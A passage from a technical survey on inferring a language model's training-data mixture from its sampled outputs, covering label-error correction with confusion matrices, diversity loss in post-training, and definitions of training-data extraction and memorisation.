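Counting data analysis as technical would raise the second limit to 28.6 percent, still well below Meta's figure. Some of Meta's smaller categories may also contain technical questions, which would widen the gap. So Magpie-Pro, as labelled, contains a smaller share of technical tasks than Meta reports.

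Labelling could account for part of this, if Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled many programming questions as requests for information. At Meta's rate, a million instructions would include 148,900 on coding, but at most 100,000 of Magpie-Pro's have that primary tag. To explain the whole difference, the labeller would have had to give about a third of the coding instructions a different primary tag. Tool use is a special case, because a conversation that involves tools may begin with a system message describing them, and Xu and colleagues sampled without one. The sampling settings may also have contributed, since most of the instructions were generated at temperatures above 1.

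The last explanation, that the model may write technical instructions less often than it saw them in training, matters most for the method. The published figures cannot separate it from the others. A useful next step would be to have a stronger model sort the instructions that Xu and colleagues sampled with temperature and top-p both at 1 into Meta's categories. That would remove the effects of the sampling settings and the category list, and some of the labelling error, but not the possible mismatch between releases.

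Ding and Wang call their result "a faithful data distribution". The comparison with Meta's figures gives some reason to doubt this, at least if Ding and Wang's sample resembles Magpie-Pro.

### What models write without a chat template

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, looked more broadly at what a model writes when its input suggests no topic and contains no chat template. They generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 models in the DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI GPT-OSS families, for a total of 256,000 texts. Each text started from one of 36 short openings, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "This article presents," or bare punctuation.

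Kwon and Zou labelled the texts with GPT-OSS-120B, which made up a category and a subcategory for each text instead of choosing from a fixed list. This produced 123 categories with at least 50 texts each. They excluded 9,682 texts that the model could not classify. They also cut off any text where it began to repeat itself over and over, which happened in 1.9 percent of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3 percent of Qwen's.

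| Family | Programming and maths together | Religion | Most common programming topic | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | Algorithm design and problem solving | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | Python | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | Fortran | 56.4% |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | Python | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1 percent of GPT-OSS's samples and maths 24.6 percent. Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1 percent, followed by psychology at 7.6 and philosophy at 6.7. Maths and programming were still among the top five categories in every model family.

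The families also differed within maths, where GPT-OSS wrote most often about number theory and the other three wrote most often about algebra, much of it basic arithmetic or simple polynomials. Claude 4.5 Opus assigned the difficulty ratings in the last column by sorting 31,732 maths and programming texts into four levels. In one text, GPT-OSS tries to recall a problem that may come from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming competition, and then plans an algorithm to solve it.

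GPT-OSS-120B belongs to one of the families it labelled, so it might have recognised technical content more readily in texts like its own. Kwon and Zou repeated the analysis with other labellers, and their main findings held.

Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions, including the answer options. Kwon and Zou suspect that Alibaba trained it on a lot of exam material. This is plausible, but such questions are also common on the web, and without Alibaba's data nobody can tell whether Qwen learned to write them in pretraining, instruction tuning or both.

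### Why template-free shares reflect all of training

These percentages are not estimates of any family's instruction-tuning mix. A neutral opening leaves the kind of document open as well as the topic. If s is the opening and z is a kind of document, such as a news article, a novel or a user's message, then

p(topic | s) = Σ_z p(z | s) · p(topic | z, s)

If the starting text is the user marker, the document is by far most likely to be a user's message, so the sum is close to the fraction of users' messages that are about the topic. The starting text "Actually," could belong to a forum comment, a line of dialogue or a chatbot's reasoning, so the sum mixes all of these.

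Suppose 80 percent of a model's continuations read like web pages and 20 percent read like chats, and programming makes up 5 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. The overall share of programming is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent. A researcher who sees only this total cannot recover the 30 percent figure, because the total would be the same if programming made up 10 percent of both groups.

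The examples in the paper look much more like documents than instructions. One Llama text is part of a story with a section called "Into the Dark", one from DeepSeek encourages the reader with Bible verses, and one from Qwen introduces a teaching module on critical thinking. When Llama's outputs became repetitive, they sometimes contained links to people's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Such material is common on the web, which suggests that pretraining strongly influences the category shares.

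Post-training also affects the samples, because all stages of training change the same parameters and removing the template from the input does not undo the later changes. GPT-OSS's attempt at the olympiad problem reads like the step-by-step reasoning that developers reinforce after pretraining. The 51.7 percent for programming and maths could therefore come from a technical pretraining set, from heavy reinforcement learning on such problems, or from both.

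In Llama's samples, literature ranks first without the template, and creative writing ranks second in Magpie-Pro, where sampling starts after the user marker. If Llama's tendency to produce fiction comes from pretraining, then pretraining also influences the samples taken after the user marker, and their category shares do not purely reflect Meta's instructions. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kwon and Zou combine several Llama models, and their literature category covers stories, whereas Magpie's tag covers requests for stories.

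The openings have some influence on which categories appear. "Let's break this down." tends to lead to an explanation, and "This article presents," to an abstract. Kwon and Zou got consistent results when they randomly divided their 36 openings in several ways, so no single phrase accounts for the results, though openings in other styles might give different shares. They also used a top-p of 0.9, a much stricter cutoff than Magpie's 0.99 or higher, which probably makes rare topics even rarer.

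Kwon and Zou avoided the chat template because it often reduced the variety of the outputs in their tests. When they put an opening such as "Let's think step by step." inside a template, the model tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted. It answered as the assistant because they had filled in the user's turn. Magpie's method leaves that turn empty, so this result does not count against it.

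### Why a preferred topic need not be a strong one

A model can have learned a great deal about a subject it rarely writes about. Less than 0.2 percent of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, the lowest rate of the four families, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. The share measures how often the model writes about law when nothing in the input calls for it, while a benchmark measures how well it answers legal questions.

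Training can change what a model tends to write about without changing what it knows. For example, practice on programming problems may make a model write about programming more often while its knowledge of law, acquired in pretraining, stays much the same. The difficulty ratings call for the same caution. Only 27.6 percent of Llama's programming texts were rated advanced or expert, but no one had asked the model for anything harder than basic Python.

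The low shares of coding and maths in Magpie-Pro also do not mean that Llama-3-70B-Instruct is bad at either. For anyone using the samples for rehearsal, data collected in proportion to what the model writes unprompted may include few examples of a skill that the model has and its users rely on. Xu and colleagues had a version of this problem when they trained base models on Magpie data, and made their supplement of technical instructions to fix it.

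## From counted samples to an estimate of the training mixture

A count of labelled samples can differ from the training mixture α for two main reasons. The labeller puts some instructions in the wrong category, so the count differs from the generation mixture π. The model may also write instructions in different proportions from those in its training data, so π may differ from α. Researchers can measure a labeller's mistakes and correct for much of their effect, but no published study seems to have measured how much π differs from α for instruction-tuning data.

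Sampling error matters much less. For a share of 20 percent and 100,000 samples, the standard error of 0.13 percentage points given earlier means a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.25 points. The margin would be 2.5 points with 1,000 samples and 0.08 points with a million. More samples don't correct labelling errors or a model's tendency to over-produce certain tasks, so beyond some tens of thousands they mostly make a biased estimate more precise.

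### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a correction for labelling errors. They developed it to estimate pretraining data, but the arithmetic works for any set of categories. They train a classifier on texts whose source they know, run it on other such texts, and record its mistakes in a confusion matrix C. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the average probability the classifier gives category j for texts from category i. For a labeller that picks a single tag, as Magpie's does, Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of those texts that receive tag j.

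Here is an invented matrix for three kinds of instruction.

| True category | Tagged as information seeking | Tagged as coding | Tagged as maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Suppose the model's instructions are really 50 percent information seeking, 20 percent coding and 30 percent maths. The labeller's count will then be

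- information seeking: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.530
- coding: 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.225
- maths: 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.245

The count understates the share of maths by 5.5 points because the labeller puts many maths questions in other categories and few other questions in maths. This error is over 20 times the margin of error from sampling.

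The same sum works in general. A sample belongs to category k with probability πₖ, and samples from category k receive tag j at the rate Cₖⱼ. The expected share of tag j is therefore Σₖ πₖCₖⱼ. If p̄ is the list of observed shares, then in matrix form

p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ

where Cᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

A researcher knows p̄ and C and wants π. Let the unknown shares be a for information seeking, b for coding and c for maths. Because the shares add up to 1, the equation for maths, 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.70c = 0.245, becomes 0.05 + 0.65c = 0.245, so c is 0.30. The equation for coding, 0.05a + 0.85b + 0.10c = 0.225, becomes 0.05 + 0.80b + 0.05c = 0.225, so b is 0.20. That leaves 0.50 for a, and all three match the true shares.

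Because real counts are noisy, solving the equation exactly can give impossible shares. If the labeller had tagged only 4 percent of the samples as maths, the same equation would give maths a share of −1.5 percent, because mislabelled samples from the other two categories should already have produced 5 percent. Luo and colleagues therefore require the shares to be non-negative and add up to 1, and choose those that minimise the squared error ‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖².

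The correction also magnifies any error in the maths count by about one and a half times, because it divides by 0.65. This is harmless when sampling error is only a quarter of a percentage point. Errors in the matrix matter more. If a researcher had measured the 0.70 on 1,000 hand-labelled maths questions, its margin of error would be about 0.028, and the estimated share of maths could be off by about 1.3 percentage points. Labelling more reference questions would then reduce the error more than sampling more instructions.

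All this assumes that the labeller makes the same mistakes on the model's instructions as on the reference texts. Under this assumption, which statisticians call label shift, the proportions of the categories may change but the texts within each category look the same. Suppose instead that the model writes unusually plain maths questions, and the labeller recognises 80 percent of them, tagging 15 percent as information seeking and 5 percent as coding. The raw count would be 51.5, 21.0 and 27.5 percent. Correcting it with the old matrix gives 47.5, 17.8 and 34.6 percent, further from the truth than the raw count.

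Xu and colleagues published Magpie's tags without such a matrix. Hand-labelling a few thousand of the instructions would provide an estimate of one and show how much of Magpie-Pro's apparent shortage of coding, compared with Meta's own figures, comes from the original tagging.

### Tests on models with public pretraining data

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models whose developers had published the pretraining mix. They gave each model neutral prompts, classified what it wrote, applied the correction and compared the result with the published shares. They score an estimate π̂ by its overlap accuracy,

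1 − ½ Σₖ |αₖ − π̂ₖ|

which is 100 percent for a perfect match and loses one point for every percentage point of data in the wrong category.

The training data of the models in the table below is divided into six categories: web text, code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers from ArXiv, and questions and answers from StackExchange. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 were tested in addition to the original eight. The last column gives the score for simply guessing that all the data came from the web.

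| Model | Corrected estimate | Uncorrected count | Guess of 100% web |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.46% | 92.77% | 81.10% |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 95.14% | 93.42% | 81.59% |
| LLaMA-1-65B | 94.26% | 93.38% | 81.59% |
| Amber-13B | 78.87% | 77.38% | 68.50% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.18% | Not reported | 95.50% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.41% | Not reported | 76.88% |

Scores near 95 percent are less impressive than they look. The correction raises accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.7 points over the uncorrected counts, so most of the accuracy comes from a good classifier. The crude guess scores most of what the method does for most models, and it beats the method on OLMo-2. Another developer's published mixture is an even better guess. LLaMA-1's shares would score about 91 percent as an estimate for OLMo-1B, and OLMo-1B's would score about the same for LLaMA-1, which is about four points below the method.

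An estimate can also score well overall while failing on small categories. ArXiv and StackExchange made up 2.3 and 2.9 percent of OLMo-1B's data, but the method estimated both at below 0.1 percent. LLaMA-1-7B shows the same pattern. This would be a problem for instruction data, where a small category can matter a great deal. For example, an estimate could miss all of Tülu 3's instructions with exact formal constraints and still score almost as well.

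Luo and colleagues also compared their method with membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. They turned these tests into estimates of shares by counting how many texts from each category the tests classified as training data. The best test scored 48 percent on OLMo-1B, but most scored close to the roughly 36 percent that comes from giving each of the six categories an equal share. These tests are therefore easy to beat, and the paper acknowledges that they were designed for a different purpose.

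The results get worse with finer categories. On three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with 17 categories in this test, the corrected estimates scored 62 to 66 percent, compared with about 52 percent for equal shares. On StarCoder, a code model with 87 programming languages, the score was 30.37 percent. The estimate for Java was zero, although Java made up 13 percent of the data, and the estimate for Python was 27 percent instead of 9. These tests were also easier than investigating a private dataset. Luo and colleagues measured the classifier's mistakes on the Pile itself for the Pile models, and on the Stack, the collection StarCoder's training data came from, for StarCoder. Someone investigating a private dataset would have to use other people's data for this step.

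The main difficulty is distinguishing very similar categories. C4 is a filtered subset of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. When Luo and colleagues treated the two as separate categories, the score fell from 95.14 to 42.42 percent for LLaMA-1-7B and from 94.46 to 19.52 percent for OLMo-1B. The scores fell because confusion between categories magnifies small errors in the count. Suppose a labeller tags 52 percent of C4 texts as C4, but also 48 percent of the other Common Crawl texts. The observed share of the C4 tag must then be between 48 and 52 percent, whatever the true mix, so a one-point error in the count becomes a 25-point error in the estimate. Magpie's tags for reasoning and maths, or for advice and information seeking, could cause a milder form of the same problem.

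The choice of prompt had a larger effect than the correction. Prompts written like explanatory text lowered OLMo-1B's score to 22.71 percent but raised Amber-13B's from 78.87 to 91.53 percent. Luo and colleagues prefer neutral prompts because they do well on most models. But a researcher who doesn't know the true mix can't tell whether neutral prompts do well on the model being studied.

The score also depended heavily on the classifier. The main classifier was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Replacing it with a simple neural network reduced OLMo-1B's score from 94.46 to 74.52 percent, even with the correction. If the matrix fully captured a classifier's mistakes, a weaker classifier should mainly add noise. The size of the drop suggests that classifiers make mistakes on generated text that the reference texts don't reveal.

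For a cleaner test, Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on seven sources in proportions they chose. The estimates scored 87.5 percent for a mix dominated by web text, 75.6 percent for a balanced one and 50.2 percent for one that was 70 percent books. Guessing equal shares for every source would have scored higher on the balanced mix, at about 83 percent, but much lower on the web-heavy one. So the estimates depend on the training data, but with large errors in some cases.

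These estimates may be more useful for comparing models. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of GPT-2's training data with toxic text, and estimated the toxic shares at 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 percent. Each estimate is two to three points too high, but the increase from one model to the next is about right. If the same held for instruction data, a researcher could learn that a developer had roughly doubled the share of coding data between two releases without knowing either share exactly.

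### From what a model writes to what it learned from

Even a perfect correction recovers only π, and using π as an estimate of α assumes that the model writes in the proportions of its training data. The overlap scores above test this assumption and the classifier together, because they compare the estimates with published training shares. The assumption seems to hold fairly well for neutral prompts and broad pretraining categories.

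Those tests used models that had not been post-trained into chat models, and Luo and colleagues name post-training as a threat to their method. They write that instruction tuning and learning from human feedback "can shift the output distribution away from the original data mixture", by which they mean the pretraining mixture. For a researcher estimating the instruction-tuning mixture, instruction tuning is the stage to measure, and the distortions come from pretraining before it and from preference tuning and reinforcement learning after it.

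Suppose, for example, that post-training exaggerates whatever was already common, so that each share in π is proportional to the training share raised to the power 1.5. A training mixture of 50, 20 and 30 percent then becomes a generation mixture of 58.2, 14.7 and 27.1 percent. Correcting the counts with the confusion matrix would recover the generation mixture, but all three figures would be wrong as estimates of the training data. Anyone who knew the power could reverse the change, but it cannot be inferred from the samples. Real distortions also need not follow one rule for all categories. A stage of reinforcement learning on maths, for instance, could raise one share alone.

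The meaning of α can also be unclear, because developers do not always use data in proportion to the size of their files. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for multilingual pretraining that applies the temperature formula to the categories' shares. At a temperature above 1, small categories make up a larger share of training than of the files. If a developer did this with instructions, the samples could at best reflect the adjusted shares, and comparing the estimate with the published files would make it look worse than it was.

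### How post-training narrows a model's output

Many experiments have found that post-trained models produce less varied text than base models. For *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a base model and its chat version eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. In all eight cases the chat model named fewer topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares officially released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on story writing and finds that the tuned models' stories vary substantially less in meaning. In most of its tests, this loss was greater for larger models. If the same is true of instructions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which both Xu's and Ding's teams sampled, may be a less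 faithful source than a smaller model.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss of output diversity through the published stages of Olmo 3. The study sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The losses are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | After instruction tuning | Further change in preference tuning | Further change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
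|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

For the Instruct version, over 40 percent of the total loss came after instruction tuning. Two models trained on the same instruction-tuning set could therefore write in different proportions if their later training differed. Karouzos and colleagues also found that variety in wording and variety in meaning can change in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Think version used more varied phrases than the base model, but its stories were much more alike. Someone who only skims a collection of samples may therefore think it more varied than it is.

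A model's outputs can become less varied and still show the right share for each category. Even if a model keeps writing the same few maths questions, maths can still make up 30 percent of its instructions. The shares change only if the model also overproduces some categories relative to others, and there is some evidence that chat models do. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a chat model for a random news item 1,024 times. With only the request as input, the model covered sports, health, politics and other subjects. When they put the same request in the full chat template, most of the headlines were about science.

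Yun and colleagues ran nine tasks on five chat models, and the chat template reduced diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Replacing the special tokens with plain words such as "user" and "assistant" restored only part of that diversity. The template suppresses much of what the model learned in pretraining, but it also brings back patterns from post-training that may distort the estimated shares.

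These experiments all measure the assistant's answers, while Magpie's method samples the user's turn, where the effect may be weaker. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured five chat models' uncertainty about the next token during simulated conversations and found that it was much higher in the user's turns than in the assistant's. Part of that difference may arise because another model wrote the user's lines, and the paper also shows that chat models are more certain when they continue their own text. In Magpie's method, the model writes the user's turn itself.

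Their results for Olmo 3 32B suggest that the stage of training matters here too. After instruction tuning alone, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only in the assistant's turn. After preference tuning, this was also true in the user's turn. If the developer has released a checkpoint saved right after instruction tuning, it may therefore be a better source of samples than the finished model.

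Sampling at a low temperature narrows the outputs further, and the effect can build up over a longer text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that at low temperatures even a base model became steadily more certain as it wrote, while at temperature 1 its uncertainty stayed about the same. Each predictable token seems to make the following ones more predictable. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this distortion, but it doesn't restore variety that the model lost in training.

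### Examples that one-turn sampling misses

Magpie's basic procedure stops when the model closes the user's first turn, so some kinds of training data have little chance of appearing. Conversations with several turns contribute only their first user turn. Suppose 20 percent of a developer's conversations are about coding and have three user turns each, while all the others have one. Coding then makes up 43 percent of the user turns, but perfect sampling of first turns would still give 20 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of user turns and the second is a share of conversations, and a developer's published table may use either.

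Examples that begin with a system prompt, as those on tool use often do, are also hard to sample by prompting with the user marker alone. Tool use makes up about 11 percent of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set. If sampling missed all of these examples, every other category's share would be overestimated by about 12 percent of its true value, so a true share of 20 percent would be estimated at about 22 percent. The confusion matrix can't correct for this, because the labeller has no examples to count from a category that the model never writes under these conditions.

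Long examples also seem to be underrepresented. Barbero and colleagues generated and filtered about 930,000 instructions with responses from OLMo 2, roughly as many as its instruction-tuning set contains. Their collection had about 850 million tokens and the original set had 1.3 billion, or roughly 900 tokens per example compared with 1,400. Their filter, which used another language model, may have removed some long texts. They also suspect that their samples contain too few instructions with precise requirements for the answer. Some training examples had much closer matches among the samples than others, so the gaps are probably uneven across the dataset.

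### A test that is still missing

No published study seems to have estimated a chat model's instruction-tuning mixture from its outputs and checked the estimate against the known mixture. Luo and colleagues tested only pretraining mixtures, and the rough comparison of Magpie-Pro with Meta's published shares does not replace such a test.

The data for a proper test already exists. Researchers could train a labeller on part of Tülu 3's public data, which has seven categories, and measure its confusion matrix on another part. Using the same dataset for both would make the label-shift assumption as plausible as it can be. They could then sample instructions from Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, use the matrix to correct the category counts, and compare the results with the true shares. Barbero and colleagues already have a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and the nearest training example for each, but they did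 not sort the samples by category.

Repeating this with the checkpoint saved after instruction tuning and with the final model would show how much preference tuning and reinforcement learning change the shares. The result would also need a benchmark, because giving all seven of Tülu 3's categories equal shares would already produce an overlap accuracy of about 78 percent. An estimate that scored 80 percent would be only slightly better.

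### Other ways to estimate a developer's data

Some researchers have tried to calculate α from π. In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start from a data mixing law, an equation fitted to experiments that predicts a model's average loss on category i from its training mixture:

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼαⱼ)

The constants cᵢ, kᵢ and tᵢⱼ describe how training on each category affects the loss on the others. Liang and colleagues then assume that the share γᵢ of category i in the generated text equals exp(−Lᵢ). Substituting this into the law and taking logarithms twice gives

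Σⱼ tᵢⱼαⱼ = log(−(log γᵢ + cᵢ) / kᵢ)

There is one such equation for each category, so a researcher who knew all the constants could solve them for α.

The assumption about γᵢ is doubtful. If a text's total loss is L, then e⁻ᴸ is the probability of that one text, which is tiny unless the text is very short. With an average loss of 1 per token, a 50-token instruction has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². A category's share is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it, so it can be 30 percent even if no single text is likely.

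Liang and colleagues could not do the full calculation because nobody had measured the constants for their test model, MAP-NEO 7B. Instead, they generated 100,000 texts from its begin token at temperature 1, sorted them with a classifier that was more than 90 percent accurate, and used the raw counts as their estimate. The estimate was about right for general web text and code, the two largest categories, but wrong for the rest. Liang and colleagues blame the classifier and the lack of data cleaning. The model may also have written in different proportions from its training data, which is the problem the equations were meant to solve.

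A more direct approach would be to fine-tune copies of a base model on many known mixtures, record what each copy writes, and fit the relation between α and π to the results. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do something similar with weights in place of outputs. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. Create 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of parameters in different proportions.
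2. For labelled examples from each category, calculate how training on the example would change each blended model.
3. Measure how closely that change points towards the fine-tuned model, and average the results by category.
4. Convert the averages into shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network trained on fine-tuning runs whose mixtures are known.

If a developer used many maths examples, training on maths should move the blended models further towards the released one than training on letters does. Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two small, older models, using four classification datasets and 40 known mixtures for each. The best version of the method was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 for both models, and a method based on membership inference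 was off by 6.3 for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2.

This is the closest existing test on fine-tuning data, but the categories were things like news topics and star ratings. The method also requires labelled examples from the developer's source, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Training a chat model from its base model also involves preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether blending still works in that case.

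Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, also use the difference between two sets of weights, but to find substitute training data. They search a large public collection for texts that would move the original model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. For a model tuned on web documents, training on the selected texts reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for training on the real data. The selected texts can work well as training data without having the same mix of categories as the real data.

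Dataset-usage inference estimates what fraction of a particular collection a developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, point out that an earlier method, DUCI, depends on training imitations of the model under investigation. Training one imitation of a 1.5-billion-parameter image generator would take over 1,500 hours on an A100 processor. Their method avoids this by having a different model produce variations of the collection's images, which serve as examples that the developer cannot have used. It takes about 43 minutes for the same generator, with an average error of about 6 percentage points, but they tested it only on image generators.

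For text, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) offers tests for single documents, whole collections and suspicious subsets, and one of its case studies concerns fine-tuning on medical questions and answers. Such methods only work for someone who already has the data. A hospital could use one to check whether a developer had trained a model on its records, but it would not learn what share of the developer's data was medical, because that also depends on data from other sources.

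## What counts as extracting training data, and how to tell it from matching a distribution

Estimating a training mixture and extracting training data can start from the same samples. To estimate the mixture, a researcher labels every sample and counts the labels. Repetitive and incoherent samples stay in, because dropping them would change the shares. To extract training data, a researcher keeps only the few samples that look memorised and checks each one against the training data.

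An estimate succeeds if its shares are close to the true ones, and overlap accuracy measures how close they are. An extraction succeeds if the texts it selects are training examples. Coverage measures how much of the dataset it recovers, as the fraction of the training set that at least one sample closely matches. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) warns against calculating a dataset's composition from extracted examples, because these are typically a biased selection.

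A claim of extraction depends on how the candidates are checked. Researchers often select candidates by the probability the model assigns them, since training raises the probability of training examples. But a model also assigns high probability to whatever it tends to write. *MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026) found that membership tests for image generators systematically misclassify a model's own new outputs as training examples. If the same holds for text, a high probability cannot prove that an instruction sampled from Llama 3 was in Meta's private data.

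### Two models with opposite results

Suppose one model is trained on the same dataset of five maths, three coding and two letter-writing pairs, and it responds to every user marker with "Write a Python function that reverses a list." Extraction succeeds because every sample is a real training example, although coverage is only 10 percent. The estimated mixture is 100 percent coding, so the overlap accuracy is 30 percent.

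Suppose a second model writes a new text each time, and 50 percent of its texts are maths, 30 percent coding and 20 percent letters. Its overlap accuracy is 100 percent, but it never outputs any of the ten original texts.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) defines over-representation and data-copying separately. A model over-represents a region of the data if it produces texts from there more often than the source does. It copies data if its outputs are systematically closer to the training set than new examples from the source would be. A model can copy without over-representing any region, for example by repeating randomly chosen training examples. Someone sampling from that model would recover both the examples and each region's share of the data.

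### Definitions of memorisation

The strictest definitions require an exact match. Carlini and colleagues introduced discoverable extraction, a test that gives the model the opening of a training text, always takes the most probable next token, and checks whether the continuation is identical to the original. *SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that GPT-J, an early open model, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data by a definition of this kind. Discoverable extraction remains the most common measure in research papers and developers' reports on new models, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes.

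Testing for discoverable extraction requires the training text, because its opening is used as the prompt. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) summarises Nasr and colleagues' definition of extractable memorisation, under which a text qualifies if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model output it exactly. The user marker can be written without that access, so this definition fits Magpie's method better.

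Near-verbatim definitions allow small changes. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences, and counted anything above 0.75 as a match. They chose that threshold by looking at examples, according to *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). Others use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. Barbero and colleagues tried this score with the 0.9 threshold from Google's report on Gemini 2.5.

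For example, "A train covers 120 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" has 60 characters. Changing the figures to 180 km and 4 hours takes two substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 2/60, or about 0.97. The new question counts as a match even though its answer is different. Rewording the original as "What is a train's average speed if it covers 120 km in 2 hours?" keeps its meaning but lowers the similarity to well below 0.9, because the words are in a different order.

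Probabilistic definitions take repeated sampling into account. If a model produces a text with probability q on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), call a text (n, p)-discoverable if its chance of appearing at least once in n samples is at least p. Some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's training questions had a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per sample. Such a question has a 63 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 samples and a 95 percent chance in about 300,000. A test that always takes the most likely token would probably miss it.

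This approach can also allow near-verbatim matches, but there are too many variants to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 12 trillion ways to choose two positions in a 50-token text and fill them with any tokens. Hayes and colleagues therefore suggest generating samples and checking how many are close enough.

Barbero and colleagues use the loosest definition in this group, approximate semantic match. A sample counts if its embedding similarity to some training example is at least 0.95, a threshold they set by hand after inspecting pairs. They accept that exact characters matter for a credit card number, but they are interested in data that are valuable for training, and they argue that two examples with the same meaning are equally useful for that purpose. The reordered question about the train would probably count as a match under this definition.

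### Separating memory from predictability

A match under any of these definitions can still be a coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give the extreme example of a user asking a chat model to repeat a sentence. The model will repeat a new sentence as reliably as one from its training data. Carlini and colleagues had disallowed such prompts. Cooper and colleagues instead require a comparison with similar texts that the model has never seen, and count a text as memorised only if its probability is higher than predictability alone would explain.

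In one test, OLMo 2 32B's base model received 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and had to continue them. Half the passages came from its training data and half from entries dated after that data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. Short exact matches can therefore occur without memorization. A request such as "Write a Python function that reverses a list" is only about ten tokens long, so finding it word for word in both the samples and the training set is weak evidence that the model memorized it.

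A text can also be memorised but practically impossible to obtain by sampling. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a later book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older texts, 68.5 percent of the novel fell within 50-token passages to which the 70B model gave a higher probability than to any passage of the later book. Only 12.3 percent of the novel was very likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They therefore propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that passes this comparison and that someone could realistically generate.

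### The held-out test

Meehan and colleagues' test applies the same idea to a model's outputs. It needs the training set, a sample of outputs, and held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training set but played no part in training. For each output and each held-out example x, the researcher measures d(x), the distance to the nearest training example. The quantity of interest is

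c = Pr[d(output) < d(held-out example)]

for one output and one held-out example picked at random. If the model writes like the source, c is about one half. If it copies all the time, c is close to 1. (Meehan and colleagues calculate the probability that the output is farther away, so in their paper copying gives a value near 0.)

Suppose three outputs have distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, and three held-out examples have distances of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20. The output is closer in eight of the nine pairs, so c is 0.89. Real tests use the same calculation but need far more examples.

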